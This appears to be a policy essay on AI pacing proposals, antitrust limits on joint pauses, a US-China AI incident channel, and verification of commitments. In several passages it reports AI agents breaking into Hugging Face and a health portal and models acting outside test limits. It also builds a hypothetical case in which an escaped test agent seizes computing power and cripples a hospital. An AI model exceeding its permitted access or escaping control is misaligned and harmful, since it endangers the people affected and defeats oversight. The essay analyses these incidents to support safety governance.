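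In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies issued a statement supporting a joint slowdown. The heads of several companies took up the subject in September, after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay about it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, partly because AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and that OpenAI's test agents had broken into Hugging Face.

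Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes a three-step plan. First, companies would give external evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked capability development. Finally, the coordination would extend to other governments, including authoritarian ones.

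A company can take the first step alone, and Anthropic committed to doing so. For the second step, Amodei thought regulating every US frontier company would be most effective, because regulation would cover those unwilling to cooperate. He also wanted the government to waive competition law so that companies could coordinate voluntarily.

Dario Amodei's competitors were unusually supportive. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that pacing was needed and promised evaluators the same access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed that development should slow. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed independent auditors but insisted that a handful of companies must not control AI. The investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives.

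Outlook India notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Altman made a definite commitment only on evaluators, and giving them access need not slow a company's research.

The American and Chinese governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Amodei's third step needs both governments, so its prospects looked poor.

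OpenAI had already slowed down on its own. After its agents misbehaved, it paused training of GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, for a little over two weeks. In mid-September, its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold while it put new safeguards in place. A leading company can therefore stop briefly without an agreement, but this doesn't show that one would stop for long while its rivals carried on.

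The White House accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay and contained no speed limit. In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, counts five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Recursive self-improvement is "full" when AI systems can improve their own capabilities without human help. The speed limit and the pacing rule go well beyond what the companies accepted in the accord.

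### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead explains that courts treat price fixing and the division of markets as illegal whatever the justification, but judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms.

US antitrust law does not automatically accept safety as a justification for an agreement between competitors. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a ban on competitive bidding among engineers. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to shoddy, dangerous work. The court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was bad. Companies that want to pause AI development together would have to avoid the same argument.

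The table gives rough judgements of the legal risk in the United States. The details would decide any real case.

| What the companies do | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other of jailbreaks, attackers and accidents | Low | It has little effect on prices or output |
| Set common safety tests and standards | Low to moderate | Courts usually apply the rule of reason, but a standard could shut out smaller rivals |
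| Test each other's released models | Low | Customers can already use them |
| Test each other's unreleased models | Moderate | Each learns about the other's product plans |
| Exchange future prices or release dates | High | It helps them avoid competing |
| Agree to pause development | High | A court could treat the pause as a limit on output |
| Fix prices or divide up customers | Illegal | No justification is accepted |

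Felstead considers a coordinated pause one of the hardest cases. Companies would tell each other when a model failed a safety threshold, and all would stop developing that type of model until they had adequate safeguards. He thinks this could be the most practical and useful safety measure available, but limits on output are a classic target of the Sherman Act.

In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Felstead thinks a promise only to stop competing might count as a decision that OpenAI made alone. But assisting the other project would require an agreement with it, which a court could see as two competitors limiting output.

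A company may always slow down on its own. US courts don't usually infer an agreement merely because rivals watch each other and act alike, which is how the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model pace themselves. But real companies can't see each other's unreleased models, and if they exchange research plans to solve this problem, they create evidence of an agreement.

A legal limit on speed would avoid much of this difficulty, because companies that obey a government rule haven't made a private agreement. US law also generally protects companies that lobby together for such a rule. Both points are practical reasons for Amodei's preference for regulation, which would also cover unwilling companies.

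#### How legal doubt deters companies

Even a small legal risk can stop a useful project, because a company that loses an antitrust case may have to pay three times the damage it caused. Suppose a joint safety project is worth $30 million to a company, and its lawyers estimate a 2 percent chance that a court will rule the project illegal and find that it caused $1 billion in damage. With triple damages, the expected cost is 2 percent of $3 billion, or $60 million, so the company should turn the project down. If it had to pay only the actual damage, the expected cost would be $20 million and the project would be worthwhile.

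Lawsuits also cost money and attract bad publicity, even when the company wins. According to Felstead, Anthropic has said that clarity on competition law would help determine whether and how companies can work together on safety standards. But a company that doesn't want to cooperate can use legal doubt as an excuse, and outsiders can't easily tell whether its concern is real.

Altman wrote that companies needn't wait for an exemption or a new law to start giving the public more confidence in their safety. He is right about external evaluators, since a company can let them in without making an agreement with a rival, but his argument doesn't extend to a joint pause.

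#### Proposed remedies

Among other ways to reduce the doubt, Felstead proposes that Congress amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and limits companies' liability to actual damages. It excludes agreements that restrict output, but Felstead would permit them when a specific danger triggers the restriction, provided the process is transparent, limited in time and open to review.

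Congress could also copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from competition law when they exchange information about cyber threats. Some of what AI companies share may already fall under that exemption, but Felstead thinks mentioning AI explicitly would be prudent.

Regulators could act without Congress. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, but they could restore and update them, with explicit protection for safety research. Felstead sees some hope of new guidelines because Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the commission, voted against the withdrawal. In the meantime, companies can use an existing procedure to ask the Department of Justice to review a specific plan, though this takes more work than relying on guidelines.

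Felstead made these proposals in March 2026, and neither Congress nor the regulators appear to have adopted them. The White House accord didn't remove the doubt either, because a president's signature doesn't exempt anyone from the Sherman Act. Gan cites a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, which warned in October that the signatories' regular meetings might raise antitrust concerns.

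Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, observes that Amodei can ask Washington for a waiver but that there is nobody to ask in Europe. Since 2004, companies in the European Union have had to judge for themselves whether an agreement's benefits justify its effect on competition, though the European Commission can give informal guidance on new questions. EU guidance is fairly favorable to joint research between partners with different skills, but this does little to help companies that want to stop research together. Because the American companies also sell in Europe, a US exemption would not fully protect them.

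### Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should regulate itself. Karpf thinks Anthropic is winning the race. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay, so a slowdown at that moment might suit it very well.

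The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* takes this objection further. It argues that established companies can afford to comply with strict rules but new ones can't, so pacing would create a cartel. It also suggests that open-source models may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI, which gives both companies a motive to support rules that restrict such models.

The objection is economically sound, because a joint pause would let companies keep selling their existing models while spending less on developing new ones. Gan's common rule is much safer than a race, but it maximises the companies' joint payoff, so a cartel would choose it too. Gan's model contains no prices, so it can't show whether customers would gain or lose. Gan thinks the model supports treating limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption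 from competition law would be harmless.

Smaller companies already complain about being left out. In August 2026, the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. Companies at the meeting can prepare for rules that the others can't read.

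One reply is that a company in the lead has the most to lose by stopping, so Amodei's proposal may go against Anthropic's interests. That depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the leader has a capability of 10, a newcomer has 6, and each can advance by 2 a year.

- **A limit on capability:** If nobody may go above 10 until better safeguards exist, the newcomer catches up in two years. The leader loses its whole advantage.
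- **A limit on speed:** If nobody may advance by more than 1 a year, the newcomer stays 4 points behind for as long as the limit lasts. It now needs four years to reach the leader's present level instead of two.

A limit on speed that applies to every company protects the leader's position, while a limit on capability lets its rivals catch up. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy resembles a limit on capability, because the company behind keeps racing until it draws level. The kind of limit a leading company proposes can therefore help show whether it is seeking a cartel.

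Regulators could also exempt companies that are well behind the frontier, since the rules are meant for the most capable models. This would answer much of the complaint that the rules crush newcomers. It would not help a developer whose open-weight model reaches the limit. Nobody can recall such a model after its release, so the rule has to restrict a competitor in order to work, and safety then conflicts with competition.

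Altman and Musk's support is weak evidence against the charge of self-interest, because their companies are established too. A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, though. The better answer to Karpf is to let a public body set the limit and decide when it ends. But Trump has said companies should police themselves, so for now the realistic alternative to self-regulation may be no restraint.

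Felstead's conditions would make a voluntary pause harder to abuse. Companies in a cartel would want a pause to last as long as it was profitable, but under his conditions it would start in response to a specific danger, expire after a set time and be open to review. Regulators could also watch prices, because companies in a genuine safety pause would still have an incentive to undercut each other on the models they already sell. If their prices rose together without an obvious increase in costs or demand, regulators should suspect that the pause had become a cartel.

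## Agreements between the United States and China

Competing companies might break the law if they agreed on a safety limit among themselves. A government can impose such a limit, but only within its own borders. The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of AI incidents and to keep people involved in some military decisions. These agreements don't restrict how fast either country develops AI.

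### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and they seem to have had different goals. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes an American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, that treated the talks as a way to manage the technology's risks. China also brought its science, planning and industry ministries and its internet regulator. It seemed to value the talks more for steadying the whole relationship, as climate talks had done before.

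In November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but little followed. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes someone who urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found the team uninterested because it took a far more laissez-faire view of AI. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without an official dialogue.

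The Trump administration changed its mind in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company withheld it from public release. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May and "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", according to a Chinese spokesman quoted in AFP's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two countries would set up a protocol, particularly to keep powerful models from non-state actors.

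Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round in September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes it as part of the two countries' trade consultations. After meeting He in New York on September 20, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

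Trump and Xi accepted the idea five days later, at the end of a summit in Washington. In a fact sheet quoted in AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), the White House announced a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry's account, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, contains the same two commitments but calls the first the "China-US AI Dialogue".

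The two governments' accounts differ mainly on what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The difference is mostly harmless, but a working protocol will need a term whose scope both governments accept.

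Both governments expected another round of the dialogue by the end of November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site udn, gave the date as November 27. By December 5, neither government appeared to have announced that the round took place or what it produced. The officials may have met privately or postponed the meeting.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement, so the public evidence for it is mainly Bessent's account.

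The Chinese account is vaguer. According to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. These statements don't contradict Bessent's version, but China hasn't publicly committed itself to it.

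Bessent also described the understanding in two ways, both quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover an automatic defence system that shoots down an incoming missile. The second might not, and it would allow AI to choose targets by itself once a person had approved the operation.

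Even a rule that a person must approve every strike could mean little in practice. If an AI system sends one officer 500 proposed targets in an hour, the officer has about seven seconds to review each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

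The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons covers far less than the Shenzhen understanding but is much clearer, because a decision to use a nuclear weapon is rare and easy to recognise. The Shenzhen understanding extends the same principle to a wider set of operations, but neither government has said which ones. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that they have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance. For now, the understanding is best treated as a shared intention that a later agreement could define.

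### What the incident channel still needs

The incident channel is more developed than the Shenzhen understanding, since both governments have committed to it in writing, but most of its design is still not public. The table draws mainly on EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), which compares the official statements.

| Design question | Public position | Settled? |
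|---|---|---|
| Will there be a channel? | Both governments agreed to create one | Yes, in principle |
| What counts as an incident? | Bessent refers to "serious" incidents involving a country's models | No |
| Who reports it at home? | No joint rule | No |
| Who sends and receives the warning? | No named office or staff | No |
| How fast? | Bessent wants swift notice, with no stated deadline | No |
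| What may the sender withhold? | No joint rule | No |
| What happens after a warning? | No agreed procedure | No |

Some Chinese negotiators seem to have the same list in mind. A participant on the Chinese side told 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, that there had been very little time in September and that the two countries planned to discuss specifics in November. According to the account, the countries should decide which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share and what to do about a country that fails to report.

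#### What counts as an incident

Experts have suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

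The breach of an Australian government health portal shows why the choice of trigger matters. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service, and that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If an American model did the same to a Chinese ministry, Triolo's trigger would cover it and Chan's probably wouldn't, even though China could easily mistake such a quiet break-in for espionage.

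A threshold based only on harm would therefore miss some of the incidents that most need explaining. But if companies had to report every unauthorised visit to every website, the few important reports could get lost among trivial ones. One solution is two thresholds. Governments would report any incident in which an AI breaks into the other country's government, military or critical infrastructure systems, and would report other incidents only if they cause serious harm.

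Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The channel could handle attacks by criminals or terrorists, which neither government wants, but no government would use it to report its own attack. The definition could cover "any AI incident that the reporting government did not authorise", much as the 1971 nuclear accidents agreement covers unauthorised incidents.

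#### Who reports at home

A government can only pass on warnings it has received. Triolo argues that both countries first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, has suggested mandatory incident reports like those in civil aviation, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

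Companies in both countries would have incidents to report. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the models that acted outside the limits of safety tests in 2026, and describes the United States as having no formal AI legislation. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that the federal government may move slowly on cooperation with China and that California could try out arrangements first. California could require its companies to report incidents to the state, but the federal government would still have to send any warning to the Chinese government.

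The governments also need people who can judge what a company tells them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that if leaders endorse cooperation but lack agencies that can evaluate models and define thresholds, they will produce "a channel rather than a process". An official who can't tell an escaped AI agent from an ordinary computer virus will either forward every report or wait too long.

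#### Who receives the warning, and how fast

The dialogue grew out of trade talks, and trade officials are an odd choice to respond to an urgent cyber alert. Triolo expects the channel to need its own technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Sisson thinks the leaders should hear quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

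A hotline between the two governments is useless if nobody answers it. American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The two governments should therefore name duty officers, give them authority to reply without waiting for a minister, and test the line regularly. Tests would also show both sides how long a reply normally takes, so they don't misread an ordinary delay in a crisis.

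A deadline would help, but it would not work if the first message had to be complete, because the company may need weeks to work out why its agent escaped. The government could instead have to send a first message within an hour or two of learning of the incident, covering only what the receiver needs to protect itself. It could send a fuller account once investigators understand the cause.

#### What the sender withholds

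Chan thinks cooperation might start with sharing limited technical information that reveals no sensitive details. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well it protects such details.

The hardest decision is whether to reveal a software flaw that an agent used to break in. The victim needs to know about the flaw to repair its other systems. But the sender's intelligence service may want to keep the flaw secret for its own hacking, and the receiver's could exploit it before telling anyone. The governments could agree in advance to reveal flaws that threaten hospitals, power grids and water systems, and leave military systems out of that promise.

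#### What happens next

In an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that EconoTimes discusses, Christopher LaRoche argues that the United States and China have no common understanding of how to respond to an incident. A technical accident could then look like an attack.

The two governments could agree that the receiver will acknowledge the warning, share what it sees on its own networks and delay any retaliation for a fixed period, unless the attack continues. Without the last condition, a government could use a false warning to delay the response to a real attack.

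### When a government would send the warning

A government whose company has caused an incident may prefer to say nothing, but a simple model shows when reporting it would be in the government's interest. Suppose an AI agent from one country has broken into a system in the other, and only the government of the agent's country knows.

Let *q* be the chance that the rival finds and traces the break-in by itself, *m* the chance that it then takes the break-in for a deliberate attack, and *R* the cost of its retaliation. A warning costs the sender *c* in embarrassment and lost secrets. The rival may still suspect an attack after a warning, but with a lower probability *n*. Sending the warning is the better choice when

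$$q\,m\,R \;>\; c + n\,R$$

With invented values of *R* = 100, *m* = 0.4, *n* = 0.1 and *c* = 5, the government expects to lose 40*q* by staying silent and 15 by giving a warning. It should therefore give the warning if it thinks the rival has more than a 37.5 percent chance of finding out anyway. The table shows the effect of changing one condition at a time.

| Condition | Reporting pays if the chance of discovery is above |
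|---|---|
| Starting example | 37.5% |
| Embarrassment and lost secrets cost 1 instead of 5 | 27.5% |
| Hiding an incident brings an extra penalty of 10 if the rival discovers it | 30% |
| The rival still suspects an attack 30 percent of the time after a warning | 87.5% |

A country can make its rival more honest by getting better at detecting intrusions. Incidents that nobody is likely to notice will mostly go unreported. These may be common, since at least two victims of Anthropic's models noticed nothing until the company contacted them.

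In this example, the receiver's belief in warnings matters even more than embarrassment. If the receiver treats most warnings as cover stories, the sender gains little by being honest. Warnings should therefore include details the receiver can check, such as the addresses the agent is using and the exact time the company will shut it down.

The penalty in the third row corresponds to Yuyuan Tantian's suggestion that failure to report should have consequences. No court could impose such a penalty on either country, but the injured government could suspend other cooperation. That government should not punish an honest report, because punishment would raise *c*. Compensating victims is compatible with this if the sender would owe at least as much after hiding the incident.

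The model is probably too pessimistic, because it leaves out two benefits of a warning. An early warning can limit the damage, which gives the rival less reason to retaliate, and a government that reports honestly is more likely to get honest reports in return. The model also treats the government as one person, whereas a real official might hide an incident to protect their career even when reporting it would be better for the country.

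### An invented incident at a hospital

Suppose an American company is testing an agent's hacking ability on a Friday evening in California, which is Saturday morning in China. Someone has configured the test badly, and the agent gets onto the open internet. While looking for computing power, it breaks into the network of a hospital in Chengdu and locks the staff out of patient records. The hospital cancels operations and turns ambulances away.

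Chinese investigators may trace the traffic to servers in the United States by the afternoon. Without a channel, they can't tell whether an AI company lost control of its agent or an intelligence agency is using the company as cover. The company might know the answer but spend the weekend consulting its lawyers.

A well-designed channel would work as follows:

1. **The company reports.** Its monitoring staff notice the agent's traffic and stop the test. Because the law gives them an hour to report, they call a federal duty officer before they know what went wrong.
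2. **The duty officer applies the threshold.** The agent has entered a foreign hospital, which counts as critical infrastructure, so nobody needs to wait to find out whether a patient has died.
3. **The United States sends a short warning.** It identifies the hospital, describes the agent's traffic, states that no government agency authorised the break-in and gives the time when the company stopped the agent.
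4. **China acknowledges and checks.** Its duty officer has the hospital block the listed addresses, and technicians see whether the traffic stopped when the company said it did. They also search other hospitals for the same traffic.
5. **The two sides exchange a fuller account.** Within days, the United States explains how the agent got in and reveals the software flaw. China reports the damage.

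The Chinese technicians could confirm where the traffic came from and when it stopped, but not what the agent's operators intended, since an intelligence agency could also stop its attack on time and blame an accident. The warning would be more convincing if the company had also reported earlier test failures and the attack had no obvious value to a spy, and much less convincing if the hospital treated senior officers.

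The incident might not be serious enough to involve the two presidents under Sisson's standard. The duty officers' authority therefore matters, because a hospital can't wait for a summit. But if patients died and the news spread, political leaders would come under pressure to respond within hours, and they would need the facts before making public accusations.

If an AI agent running on an open-weight Chinese model disabled a hospital in Ohio, the person running it could be anywhere. The model's developer, such as Moonshot, could not see who had downloaded it or switch off every copy, and the Chinese government might first hear of the attack from the news. The United States would have to make the first call, so a communication channel between the two governments needs to carry questions from the country attacked as well as warnings from the country where the threat originated. China might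 truthfully answer that it does not know who is responsible, and American officials might not believe it.

This second case also shows why companies have to be involved. Moonshot might know how to recognise its model's traffic or make the model stop, even though it does not control the copy. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was a key element missing from the proposed system.

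### Unofficial talks between experts

Experts can work on such questions before their governments are ready to. Diplomats call meetings that mix officials with outsiders "Track 1.5", and meetings where nobody acts in an official role "Track 2". China and the United States held the third round of one Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing in August 2026, with AI on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). Chinese agencies, local authorities and think tanks took part, as did American participants including the Asia Society.

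Politicians use similar meetings to send messages. On November 13, Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi called for more dialogue and cooperation on AI when he met Americans visiting Beijing for an exchange between the two countries' political parties. VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) reports that he also objected to treating too many matters as security issues.

Unofficial participants can discuss a definition of an incident without committing a government to it. They could also rehearse the hospital case, with Americans and Chinese each playing their own country's duty officers, to find out which details they disagree about.

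It is hard to tell how much influence these AI dialogues have had. Participants have a reason to think them useful, and the 2026 talks revived after the release of a frightening model rather than a breakthrough among experts. The dialogues' most likely contribution is that proposals are ready when officials want them.

### How far cooperation can go

Most analysts who welcome the channel expect little from it at first. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, considered the September meeting a success because the two sides agreed to keep talking. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that a warning system requires only that the two countries acknowledge they are both vulnerable, not that they trust each other first.

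Sun is right about setting up a channel but less so about using it. In the model above, a sender can do better by staying silent when the receiver distrusts it. The governments can still begin without trust if their first warnings are about incidents that the receiver can check for itself.

Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, offered a more self-interested reason to talk. In remarks quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), she argued that dialogue lets the United States see China's progress, failures and vulnerabilities. She also mentioned knowing how to exploit those vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it gives Chinese officials a reason to disclose less.

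Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may already have achieved close to the most the relationship can accommodate. He told a panel that the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. Chan thinks a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Harjani expects the companies to keep seeking an advantage whatever the governments agree to.

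American officials have mostly supported this narrower view. Bessent said in November that the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release but should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, but added that "we have to be careful".

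American willingness to talk may also depend on the country's lead in AI. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that Bessent said in May he didn't think there would be discussions on AI if China were leading. Chan similarly thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks. If they are right, the dialogue is fragile, because the lead may be only a few months.

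Many Chinese officials and scholars want cooperation to go further. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who supports the dialogue but wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Yuyuan Tantian also wants more countries to have a say, since the effects of powerful models and fake videos would spread well beyond the two rivals. These views conflict directly with Trump's opposition to global rules, so a proposal that begins with the United Nations is unlikely to make much progress while he is president.

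Many Chinese experts support working with the United States on safety. But at a forum in Hong Kong, several of them opposed new calls from Amodei and Altman to slow AI development, DonanımHaber reports. Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, said that development matters most and that restrictions should target systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Xue Lan of Tsinghua thinks AI has already begun to improve itself, but he doesn't favour slowing down either. Both governments have also resisted the kind of pacing that Amodei proposes.

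Pre-release testing is probably the most promising next subject, because people on both sides have already raised it. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese business publication Caixin, Gilad Abiri argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent expects an exchange of testing practices. Abiri's subject goes further, because companies could ignore what they learn from an exchange, but a duty would bind them.

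McGuire may well be right that the relationship can't support a much larger agreement now, but the governments could fill most of the gaps in the incident channel without one. Neither country would have to give up an advantage in AI to name a duty officer, test a line and agree on the first few sentences of a warning. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could approve these details even if they agree on nothing else about AI.

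## Checking that a rival keeps its word

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, told Fox News in September 2026 that it would be impossible to verify whether China honoured a commitment on AI. He contrasted this with the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, saying, "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). Samm Sacks, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told the news agency that a formal agreement may be near impossible but isn't necessary. She thinks Trump and Xi only have to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both of them.

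*The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, a Korea Times column from the same month, proposes "mutual visibility" in place of trust. Each government would learn what the other fears and how it is responding, so that neither could use its suspicions as an excuse to race. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, wants a firmer pact, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. That pact would not require trust either, but each side would need enough confidence that the other was also constrained.

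These views conflict less than they seem to, because some promises need much more checking than others. Let *G* be what a party gains by breaking a promise, *q* the chance that its rival finds out in time to respond, and *F* what the response costs the party. Keeping the promise is the better choice when

$$qF > G$$

If one side would gain 10 by breaking a promise and lose 40 from its rival's response, a 25 percent chance of being caught is enough to offset the gain. If it would gain 100, even certain detection would not deter it, and if it would gain nothing, the rival does not need to check. David Sacks's objection is strongest for promises that are tempting to break and hard to observe, such as a limit on training.

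### What a rival would have to observe

| Promise | What a rival has to find out | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Warn of serious incidents | Whether an incident happened, and when the other government learned of it | Some incidents leave few traces outside the company |
| Test models before release | Whether the tests took place, how thorough they were and what the company did about the results | A published score reveals little about the effort behind it |
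| Limit the size of training runs | How much computing power each run used | The same chips do permitted and prohibited work |

When a government fails to warn a rival about an AI incident, the rival can usually find out only by discovering the incident itself. Even then, the rival has to know when that government learned of the incident to judge whether a warning was overdue. A law requiring companies to report incidents to their own government within a fixed time would leave dated records, which investigators could later compare with the date of any warning.

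The easiest way to check whether a developer has met a testing duty is to see whether it published any results. Even this check would expose gaps. Concordia AI, a research group cited by The Korea Times, found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results alongside any release over the past year. But a developer can publish results and still release a dangerous model. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, points out that evaluating risks achieves little if nobody can stop a system that fails. A useful testing duty therefore has to include a rule about what happens after a bad result, and the rival has to be able to check that the developer follows it.

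A limit on training requires the most intrusive checks. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set amount of computation and let a joint body monitor it. The monitors might need to know how many chips a cluster contains, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and something about what they are computing. A rival could use the same information to learn how fast the inspected country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites serve its armed forces.

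The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in 1963 while negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. According to War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The talks failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

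Negotiators of an AI agreement could also leave out what they can't check. They might limit only the largest training runs, which need big buildings and a lot of electricity. But such a limit would weaken over time, because better algorithms reduce the computing power that a given capability requires. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100 units of computing power to train today and the requirement halves every year. A limit of 30 units would block it now, but in two years training the model would take only 25. The governments would have to lower the limit regularly or accept that it only delays dangerous models.

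### Evaluators inside companies

Two American companies have begun to let external evaluators work inside them. In October 2026, Anthropic gave employee-like access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

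The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. It relies on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

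| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | What OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI approves the staff in advance |
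| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with a limit on using what staff say |
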